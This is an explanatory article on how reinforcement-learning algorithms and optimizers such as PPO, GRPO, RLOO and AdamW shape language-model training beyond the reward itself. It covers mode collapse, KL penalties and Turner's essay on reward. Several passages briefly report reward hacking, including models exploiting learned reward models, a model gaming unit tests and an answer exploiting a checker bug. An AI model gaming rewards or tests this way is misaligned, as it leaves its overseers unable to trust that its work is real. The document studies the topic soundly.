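# How the optimizer, and not only the reward, shapes what a language model learns

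## How reinforcement learning turns a reward into changed weights

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the input for the next position. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first and longest phase of training makes the network better at predicting existing text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and doesn't need existing text to copy. The model writes its own answers, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

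The reward is a single number given to a finished answer. Training turns that number into a weight update, which is a list of billions of small changes, through a chain of calculations with settings that somebody has to choose. What the model learns therefore depends on those calculations and settings as well as on the reward. The word "optimizer", used broadly, covers the whole chain.

The policy is the model regarded as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ when the weights are $\theta$. The starting model is the model before reinforcement learning began.

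### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough settings to follow a training step with real numbers. The company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems, directly after pretraining. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a rule-based checker scored every one. The training algorithm then gave each answer an advantage, a measure of how much better it had scored than a baseline, in this case the average of the 16. Training should make answers with above-average scores, which have a positive advantage, more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

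The training code computed a single number, the loss, from the advantages and the token probabilities. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer then used the gradient to update the weights, and the next step began.

Each update used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 problems. For speed, the model wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the code shuffled them into 16 batches with one update per batch. By the last batch, the weights had already changed 15 times since the model wrote those answers. Much of the method described below exists to handle the difference between the weights that produced the answers and the weights being updated. Over 10,400 updates, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

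### Where the reward comes from

A learned reward is the output of a second network, the reward model. Usually, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training fits the reward model to their choices. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training a language model on this reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

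A verifiable reward comes from a program. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the program checked the model's final answer to a math problem against the known solution, or compiled the model's code and ran it on test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning inside the required tags.

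DeepSeek did not use learned rewards for reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. This failure, called reward hacking, means scoring highly in a way the designer did not intend. Open-ended requests have no checker, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for them when it developed the later DeepSeek-R1. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with labelled answers. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

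The source of the reward and the algorithm that processes it are separate choices. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a learned reward model, though it is now closely associated with verifiable rewards.

### Expected reward and the policy gradient

The quantity that reinforcement learning is meant to increase is the expected reward, $J(\theta)$: the average reward over prompts from the training set and answers from the current policy. Its gradient is

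$$
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $b(x)$ is the baseline. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ gives the direction to move the weights to make answer $y$ more likely. The factor in front of it, reward minus baseline, is the advantage, which determines how far to move the weights and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

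*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from $J$ in a few lines. $J$ is the sum, over every possible answer, of the answer's probability times its reward, and there are too many possible answers to list. But the derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Substituting this into the derivative of the sum gives an average over answers that the model itself produces, which can be estimated from a sample. The reward doesn't need to be differentiated, so a compiler or a string comparison can supply it.

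Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward doesn't change this average, because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, whatever the weights. If every answer received the same upward push $b$, and each turned up as often as its probability dictates, the average push would be $b$ times the gradient of that total. The total is constant, so its gradient is zero: $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. This argument requires that $b$ not depend on the particular answer whose reward it is subtracted from.

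Training uses a baseline because the pushes from different answers do not cancel in a small sample. If a scorer gives 100 to bad answers and 101 to good ones, an update without a baseline would push up every sampled answer almost equally hard. Which answers happened to be sampled would then affect the update far more than the one-point difference in score. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 leaves a push of +0.5 for good answers and −0.5 for bad ones.

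### Four algorithms, four ways to compute the advantage

REINFORCE (1992) uses the formula above but estimates the true average from sampled answers. A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far in training. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several answers to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the *other* answers as each one's baseline. With $k$ answers,

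$$
A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j .
$$

The baseline for each answer excludes that answer's reward, so the condition from the proof holds exactly. Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019, and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to RLHF.

PPO, proximal policy optimization, is the most elaborate of the four. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It relies on a value model, another network that learns to predict how much reward is still to come from an unfinished answer. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted at that point, and it can differ from token to token. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much the calculation relies on the value model's later predictions instead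 of the reward that actually arrived. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the reward received from that point on minus the prediction. In language-model training, PPO can require four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the value model and the reward model.

Ahmadian and colleagues questioned whether this added complexity is worthwhile for language models. PPO was developed in settings where the policy starts from random weights and its gradients are very noisy, so a value model that reduces the noise is useful even if its predictions are somewhat inaccurate. A pretrained language model starts with most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so it may need less noise reduction. In their PPO runs, reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to rely more on the value model.

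GRPO, group relative policy optimization, drops the value model too. *DeepSeekMath* gave two reasons. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, a heavy burden on memory and computation, and it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

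$$
A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .
$$

Now take one prompt with four answers, of which one is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. For the correct answer the other three average 0, and RLOO gives $1 - 0 = +1$. For each wrong answer the others average 1/3, and RLOO gives −1/3. GRPO first subtracts the mean of all four, 0.25, leaving 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3\times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$, and dividing by it gives about +1.73 and −0.58. (This uses the definition in Shen and colleagues, which divides the squared deviations by $G$. Code that divides by $G-1$ gets a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.)

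| Algorithm | What the reward is compared with | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | running average of past rewards, say 0.4 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| RLOO | mean of the other three answers | +1 | −1/3 |
| PPO | value model's prediction at each token | differs by token | differs by token |
| GRPO | mean of all four, then division by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |

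Filling in the PPO row requires a trained value model. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.25 at the start of the correct answer and 0.9 after the decisive step of the solution. With $\lambda = 1$ and no other terms in the reward, the first token gets an advantage of +0.75, and tokens after the decisive step get only +0.10.

RLOO and GRPO are more similar than their formulas suggest. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting the mean of the whole group and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ gives exactly the RLOO advantage; here $0.75 \times 4/3 = 1$. Including an answer's own reward in its baseline therefore only shrinks the advantages by a constant factor. On this prompt, both algorithms push in the same direction, but GRPO's advantages are 1.73 times as large. With two correct answers out of four, the factor would be 1.5, so dividing by the standard deviation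 also changes how much each prompt counts relative to others, which is a source of bias. If all four answers earn the same reward, the prompt contributes no reward signal under either algorithm.

### The GRPO loss, term by term

The advantage is only one ingredient. The full loss, in the form that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is easiest to build up from single tokens. Token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

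$$
u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t} .
$$

Averaging over the tokens of an answer gives that answer's score $U_i$, and averaging over the answers in the group, then over prompts, gives the loss, with a minus sign because training code minimizes losses:

$$
U_i = \frac{u_{i,1}+u_{i,2}+\dots+u_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_1+U_2+\dots+U_G}{G}\right].
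$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $G$ | number of answers sampled for the prompt |
| $A_i$ | advantage of answer $i$: its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation |
| $\lvert y_i\rvert$ | length of answer $i$ in tokens (the length divisor) |
| $\rho_{i,t}$ | probability ratio: token $t$'s probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it |
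| $\varepsilon$ | clipping bound |
| $D_{i,t}$ | estimate of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model |
| $\beta$ | strength of the KL penalty |

The ratio and the clip come from PPO. An ordinary policy gradient is valid only for answers that the current policy wrote, so they have to be discarded after one update. Schulman and colleagues wanted to make several updates per batch. The ratio corrects for the change in the policy since sampling by giving more weight to tokens that have become more likely and less to those that have become less likely. Without a limit, the ratio can cause very large updates, so PPO clips it. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value they suggested, and a token in a correct answer had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. Once its probability passes 0.12, the clipped term becomes constant and the token stops contributing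 to the gradient. For a token in a wrong answer, the same happens below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clip one-sided, so if the probability of the token in the correct answer has fallen to 0.05, the token still contributes to the gradient, which can raise its probability again.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. The negative score comes from a single task, on which the unclipped version did worse than random. These results are good evidence that the clip helps small networks learning from scratch, but rather weak evidence about language models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip affected less than 5% of the loss in their RLHF runs. In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy got one update per batch of answers, so every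 ratio was exactly 1 when the gradient was taken and the clip had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports $\varepsilon = 10$ for the first reinforcement-learning stage of the full model. Since a ratio cannot be negative, only the upper bound of 11 could have had an effect.

The KL term is older than GRPO as well. RLHF used it to keep the policy from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model, and PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward, token by token. *DeepSeekMath* moved it out of the reward and into the loss, to keep the advantage calculation simple, with the estimate

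$$
D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1 ,
$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities of the token under the reference model and the current policy. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The strength $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty tied the model to its own recent past more than to its starting point. Lambert notes that many projects with verifiable rewards now leave the penalty out.

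The length divisor averages over the tokens of each answer, so that a long answer and a short one count equally in the loss. It has the least formal justification, since according to Lambert it comes from common implementation practice and does not appear in a formal derivation. It affects how long the model's answers become.

Right after sampling, all ratios are 1, so each answer contributes its advantage to the loss. Advantages within a group add up to zero. Leaving the KL term aside, the loss is therefore zero whether the model got one or three of four answers right, but its gradient is not zero. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that the value of the loss doesn't show whether the policy is improving. The formula is used to produce a gradient, and whether that gradient points in the same direction as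 the gradient of $J$ depends on every term in the formula.

### Variants since 2025

PPO became the standard algorithm for RLHF in the early 2020s, and GRPO was introduced in February 2024. Many replications of DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO after the model's release in January 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists it for Skywork-OR1, Light-R1, MiMo and DeepScaleR, among others, each with a reward for accuracy. Researchers soon modified it. DAPO raises the upper clipping bound and averages the loss over all tokens instead of answer by answer. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it replaces the length divisor with a constant. GSPO computes one ratio for a whole answer, and CISPO caps the ratio without switching off any token's gradient. Fontana and colleagues express ten such methods in one general formula, in which they differ only in the weight on each token, the definition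 of the ratio and the penalty term.

People combine these parts in different ways, sometimes for practical rather than theoretical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for training a science and mathematics model, starts from GRPO, drops the standard deviation, uses an asymmetric clip and ignores answers that hit the length limit. It also drops the KL penalty, because the policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. Two training runs can therefore both be called GRPO but produce quite different updates from the same rewards.

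### From gradient to new weights

The steps described so far are part of the policy-optimization algorithm, which turns rewards into a loss. The weight optimizer then turns the gradient of that loss, $g$, into a change of weights. Papers often describe the weight optimizer in half a sentence. Schulman and colleagues, for example, mention plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and add that Adam usually performs better.

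SGD moves each weight against its gradient, by a distance proportional to the gradient's size: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate ($3\times10^{-6}$ for DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $m$ of its recent gradients and $v$ of their squares. After a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, it updates

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\delta},
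$$

with $\delta$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step $\hat m$ is just the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ its absolute value, so nearly every weight moves by the same distance $\eta$, whether its gradient was large or small. On later steps the update also carries traces of earlier batches. The usual choice for GRPO, according to Fontana and colleagues, is AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights) as a separate term. Given the same model, the same answers and the same loss, SGD and AdamW receive an identical gradient and return different models.

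## Three ways an algorithm can shape learning under a fixed reward

Two algorithms can produce different models from the same reward for three reasons. First, an algorithm may have a hidden objective, meaning that its updates increase something other than expected reward. Second, it may have an implicit bias, meaning that when several policies earn the same reward, the algorithm determines which one training reaches. Third, both algorithms may be approaching the same policy along different paths when training stops, before either has reached it.

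A hidden objective changes the end point, so longer training doesn't remove its effect. For example, some algorithms add an entropy bonus, a term that favors spreading probability widely. In the small decision problems of *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), policy gradient with this bonus converged to a partly random policy that earned less reward than the best one. In the same experiments, policy gradient without the bonus took an indirect route to the optimum, moving from one corner of the space of possible solutions to the next.

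Other causes can produce similar symptoms. One is a badly specified reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe leads to it. If a reward gives credit for citations because accurate answers tend to have them, a model may learn to add citations at the expense of accuracy. The fault is then in the reward, and even an algorithm that maximizes expected reward perfectly will reproduce it. Another cause is the starting model, which may already produce one style of answer more often before training on the reward begins. The third is chance. If an answer has probability 0.1, a group of four samples will miss it about two times in three, so two runs of the same algorithm can diverge merely because they drew different samples.

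### Three answers, two of them correct

A small example separates these influences. A model can give three answers to a prompt, with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first two are correct and earn 1, and the third earns 0. The policy has one adjustable score $z_i$ per answer, and a softmax turns scores into probabilities: $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Expected reward is $J = \pi_1+\pi_2$, which is 0.7 at the start. There is no sampling, clipping or penalty, so the updates are deterministic and neither algorithm has an objective other than $J$.

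Exact gradient ascent follows the gradient of $J$ with respect to the scores. Natural gradient ascent also climbs $J$, but it measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the scores change. In very small steps, the two rules are

$$
\text{exact gradient:}\quad \frac{dz_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J), \qquad\qquad \text{natural gradient:}\quad \frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - J .
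$$

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | First update, natural gradient | First update, exact gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.21 |

Natural gradient ascent raises both correct answers' scores equally, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 6 to 1. Exact gradient ascent raises the more likely answer's score six times as fast as the other's, only because that answer was already six times as likely.

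The extra factor $\pi_i$ comes from averaging over the answers the policy gives. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the update from a single sampled answer. That answer's score changes in proportion to $(1-\pi)A$, where $A$ is the advantage, and the other scores move the opposite way, so the changes add up to zero. One sample of the rare correct answer therefore raises its score by 0.27, compared with 0.12 for a sample of the common one. But the common answer is sampled six times as often, and it also gains most of what the wrong answer loses. Averaging over the three possible samples gives the +0.18 and +0.03 in the table.

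The growth of the ratio has a closed form, which Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derived with a change of variable. Let $v_i = e^{-z_i}$. Under exact gradient ascent, $v_i$ changes at the rate $-(r_i-J)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the softmax and is the same for every answer. The values $v_1$ and $v_2$ therefore fall at the same speed, and the difference $c = v_2 - v_1$ never changes. This gives

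$$
\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_1}.
$$

If the starting scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, then $v_1 = 1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ and $v_2 = 1/0.1 = 10$, so $c \approx 8.33$ and the ratio starts at 6. The score updates add up to zero, so the product $v_1v_2v_3$ stays fixed at about 55.6. With $c$ and this product fixed, $v_1$ is about 0.259 when accuracy reaches 99%, and the ratio is $1 + 8.33/0.259 \approx 33$.

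| Accuracy | Exact gradient: answers 1 and 2 | Ratio | Natural gradient: answers 1 and 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (start) | 0.600 and 0.100 | 6 | 0.600 and 0.100 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.823 and 0.077 | 11 | 0.771 and 0.129 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.961 and 0.029 | 33 | 0.849 and 0.141 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.989 and 0.010 | 103 | 0.856 and 0.143 | 6 |

As training continues, $v_1$ approaches zero and the second answer disappears, although it is just as correct as the first. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, for any number of options whose rewards are not all equal, exact gradient ascent drives the probability of every inferior option to zero. They also show that, among the best options, whichever started out likelier keeps becoming more likely relative to the others.

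Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, equate the natural-gradient rule with the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, of all the policies with maximum reward, the rule reaches the one closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. Here, that policy's probabilities are 6/7 and 1/7. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) gives a weaker result of the same type for an algorithm that trains a value model alongside the policy. According to Müller and Cayci, this result limits how fast the probability of a good action can shrink but does not identify the final policy.

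A small change to the rewards shows why stopping early can matter. If the first answer earns 0.9 instead of 1, the second is strictly the best, and both algorithms would eventually put all the probability on it. Expected reward starts at 0.64. Natural gradient ascent raises the first score by 0.26 and the second by 0.36, so the second answer immediately becomes more likely relative to the first. Exact gradient ascent raises them by 0.156 and 0.036, so at first the second answer becomes less likely relative to the first. This trend reverses only when the wrong answer has almost disappeared. If training stops before then, the model favors the slightly worse first answer more strongly than it did at the start.

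In real training, a language model has no separate score for each answer, and a weight change that helps one answer affects many others. Neither PPO nor GRPO follows either rule exactly. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) also shows that the natural-gradient, or replicator-style, update is noisier than the ordinary one when estimated from samples, because it divides by the probability of the sampled answer to make up for how rarely that answer appears. In the ordinary update, that division cancels against the factor $\pi_i$.

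### Collapse onto one answer

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same exact-gradient rule. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate $\pi_iA_i - \pi_jA_j$. For two equally good answers, this rate is positive whenever the first is likelier, so its lead grows. They draw the broader conclusion that maximizing expected reward makes collapse onto a few answers inevitable, whatever the optimization algorithm.

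The three-answer example contradicts the last part. Natural gradient ascent maximizes the same expected reward but leaves the ratio unchanged, so collapse among equally good answers depends on the update rule as well as the objective. When collapse does occur, the ratio grows more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues describe, because a correct answer's advantage is $1-J$, which shrinks as accuracy rises. Late in training, the ratio grows only with about the square root of training time.

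Their experiments still suggest that something like this happens in practice. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. On HypoSpace, a benchmark that measures how many of the valid solutions to a problem a language model can find, GRPO-trained models recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the three-dimensional structures and 10% of the Boolean programs. Models trained with a modified version, IPS-GRPO, recovered 44%, 90% and 61% with the same reward definitions and sampling budget.

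IPS-GRPO divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group. In theory, the policy then settles at probabilities proportional to reward. In the three-answer example, each correct answer would end up with a probability of one half, and the first answer's score would initially fall even though it is correct. But if one answer earned 1 and another 0.5, the worse one would keep a third of the probability, and average reward would settle at 0.83 instead of 1. The modification thus replaces an implicit bias with an unstated objective, which is to sample answers in proportion to their reward rather than to maximize average reward. That may suit someone looking for many candidate molecules, but it is a poor choice when only the best answer is useful.

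### The underdetermination argument

These results support a general argument that the algorithm helps decide what a model learns:

1. The reward leaves the policy underdetermined, because many policies earn the same reward.
2. Training is finite, so even a unique best policy may remain out of reach.
3. Practical updates are not the gradient of expected reward.
4. So the final policy depends partly on the algorithm.

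The first premise is true of verifiable rewards. A checker that grades only the final answer gives the same score to a short proof and a long one, or to a polite response and a curt one. The premise is less certain for a learned reward model, whose scores are so finely graded that two different responses will rarely tie. A KL penalty also weakens it, because the reward minus the penalty can have a single best policy even when the reward alone has many.

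Much of the algorithm's influence then comes from finite training, because near-ties in reward can last for the whole run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, still got about a fifth of its AIME answers wrong when training ended. The policy can also keep changing after the accuracy curve flattens. In the three-answer example, as accuracy goes from 99% to 99.9%, the reward rises by less than one point, but the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities triples.

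The third premise holds for GRPO and PPO as people usually run them, but not for every algorithm. RLOO with one SGD step per fresh batch follows an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Fontana and colleagues illustrate the difference in group-based methods. If every answer in a group opens with the same tokens, the updates to those tokens should cancel, because the advantages add up to zero. If the algorithm weights answers unequally, part of the update remains, even though it doesn't come from any difference in reward between openings. But the conclusion doesn't need this premise, because both rules in the three-answer example optimize expected reward itself and still reach different solutions.

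The argument shows that the algorithm can matter, but not that its effect is large or important. A shift from 6-to-1 to 33-to-1 may be harmless between two phrasings of the same fact, but it would not be harmless between an honest solution and one that exploits a bug in the checker. The size of these effects has to be measured.

### Is a KL penalty just part of the reward?

One objection is that the KL penalty, the best-known way in which algorithms differ, should count as part of the reward. Subtracting a penalty changes what the model is rewarded for, so we should expect different behavior. The usual form of PPO gives this objection some support, because it subtracts the penalty from the reward.

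But unlike a checker's score, the penalty depends on the current policy and the starting model, so one answer can receive different penalties at different times in the same run. Müller and Cayci also prove that natural gradient ascent with no penalty, stopped at time $t$, gives exactly the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength $1/t$. In the three-answer example, accuracy reaches 99% at $t \approx 3.75$, which corresponds to a penalty of strength 0.27. If the penalty counts as part of the reward, then so should the decision of when to stop. It is clearer to use "reward" only for the number given to an answer and to report the penalty separately.

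### Does good tuning remove the differences?

Another objection is that differences between algorithms mostly reflect bad settings. Published comparisons suggest this, because they disagree so much that they are unlikely to all describe fixed properties of the algorithms. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports almost equal scores for PPO and GRPO, 0.567 and 0.575, after training a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle for 250 steps. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), which trained models to answer questions by searching for documents, GRPO runs frequently collapsed while PPO and REINFORCE converged. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++, a relative of REINFORCE.

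Some gaps between algorithms do remain after tuning. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compared GRPO with a new algorithm, CompPO, over five random seeds. Final accuracy was 61.4% for CompPO and 53.8% for GRPO, and every CompPO run beat every GRPO run. The final gap stayed between 7.2 and 8.0 points at three learning rates, with the better KL setting for each algorithm. This is fairly good evidence, though it comes from the paper that proposed CompPO, and the GRPO runs used only 16 answers per update.

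The objection also has a logical gap, because people usually tune for reward, and equal reward does not imply equal behavior. Both algorithms in the three-answer example easily reach 99% accuracy. A different learning rate would only change how fast each one follows its path, at least while steps are small, and the ratios at 99% would still be 33 and 6. Tuning can remove a difference caused by slow or unstable training, but tuning for reward does not select against an implicit bias that leaves the reward unchanged.

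### Turner's argument about reward

In a related argument, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake, though many people assume it does. Such an agent, which Turner calls a reward optimizer, would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

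The argument starts with the update, which strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. As Turner puts it, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment concern trash and cans, so the button press strengthens those. A robot trained this way could later learn what the button does and still have no reason to press it.

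Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward, so it need not produce agents that seek reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This applies the underdetermination premise to motives instead of answers. Turner also rejects arguments from theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy, because they assume that the agent tries everything, which a real agent will not do.

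Turner says the choice of algorithm might affect what an agent ends up valuing. But as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute local changes, the choice should not affect the claim that reward acts as a source of updates rather than a statement of what is good. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without planning over predicted outcomes.

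The pseudonymous writer gwern criticized that limit, replying that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The exchange prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner accepts the point in the essay for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by calculating which will bring the most reward. The essay's argument does cover language models trained with PPO or GRPO, but with a complication that Turner mentioned and did not analyze. These models have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they may reason about how to score well from the start, and an update can strengthen that reasoning like any other.

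In a review published with the essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that nobody should treat reward-seeking as true by definition. Järviniemi later added that it is still very likely, citing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming unit tests. Another commenter suggested that Turner and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had disagreed about this after a talk, were partly talking about different things, because training can optimize for maximum reward without the trained policy doing so. Turner didn't think that explained the disagreement.

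Judging by the example, the essay's modest claim about what reward does seems right, but its stronger forecast about motives doesn't follow from that claim. The three-answer policy ends up answering correctly almost every time under either algorithm, and we can't tell from its probabilities whether a model that has them cares about reward, correctness or neither.

### A clean test

To attribute a difference to the algorithm, an experiment has to hold the reward, the prompts, the starting model and the amount of computation fixed. It also has to tune each algorithm with equal effort and repeat every run with several random seeds. Few published comparisons do all of this. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* observes that differences in prompts, reward design and engineering often obscure the algorithm's effect in work on deep research agents. Equal computation is also hard to define, because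 PPO trains a value model and GRPO doesn't, so the same number of sampled answers can require different amounts of computation.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) comes close to a fair comparison of the algorithms. It searched extensively over settings for GRPO, PPO and DPO, ran them with five seeds, and compared how much reward each gained for a given KL divergence from the starting model. That is better than comparing final scores, since one algorithm may score higher simply by moving further from that model. DPO fits the comparison less well because it learns directly from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answer pairs, not from newly scored answers.

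A clean test should also compare the algorithms on something besides reward, such as answer length, flattery or the variety of correct solutions, at points where they have earned equal reward. Longer runs can then help identify the cause of any difference. If the difference disappears with more training, it came from stopping early. If it persists while both algorithms earn the maximum reward, the cause is an implicit bias. If one algorithm levels off at a lower reward however long it trains, a hidden objective is a likely cause, though the algorithm may also have stopped exploring.

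## The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is not symmetric, so there are two ways to compare a policy $\pi$ with the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$
\text{reverse KL:}\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{forward KL:}\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} .
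$$

Reverse KL and forward KL are both zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Reverse KL averages over answers from the policy, and forward KL averages over answers from the starting model. They differ most when the policy no longer gives an answer that the starting model gives. In the three-answer example, the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first two answers are correct. If training moved the policy to 0.99, 0 and 0.01, the reverse KL would be 0.46, because an answer with probability zero under the policy adds nothing to the average. The forward KL would be infinite, because the starting model still gives the second answer.

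RLHF normally subtracts reverse KL, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the expected reward. This changes which policy is best.

### The best policy under the penalty

The quantity to maximize is

$$
F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).
$$

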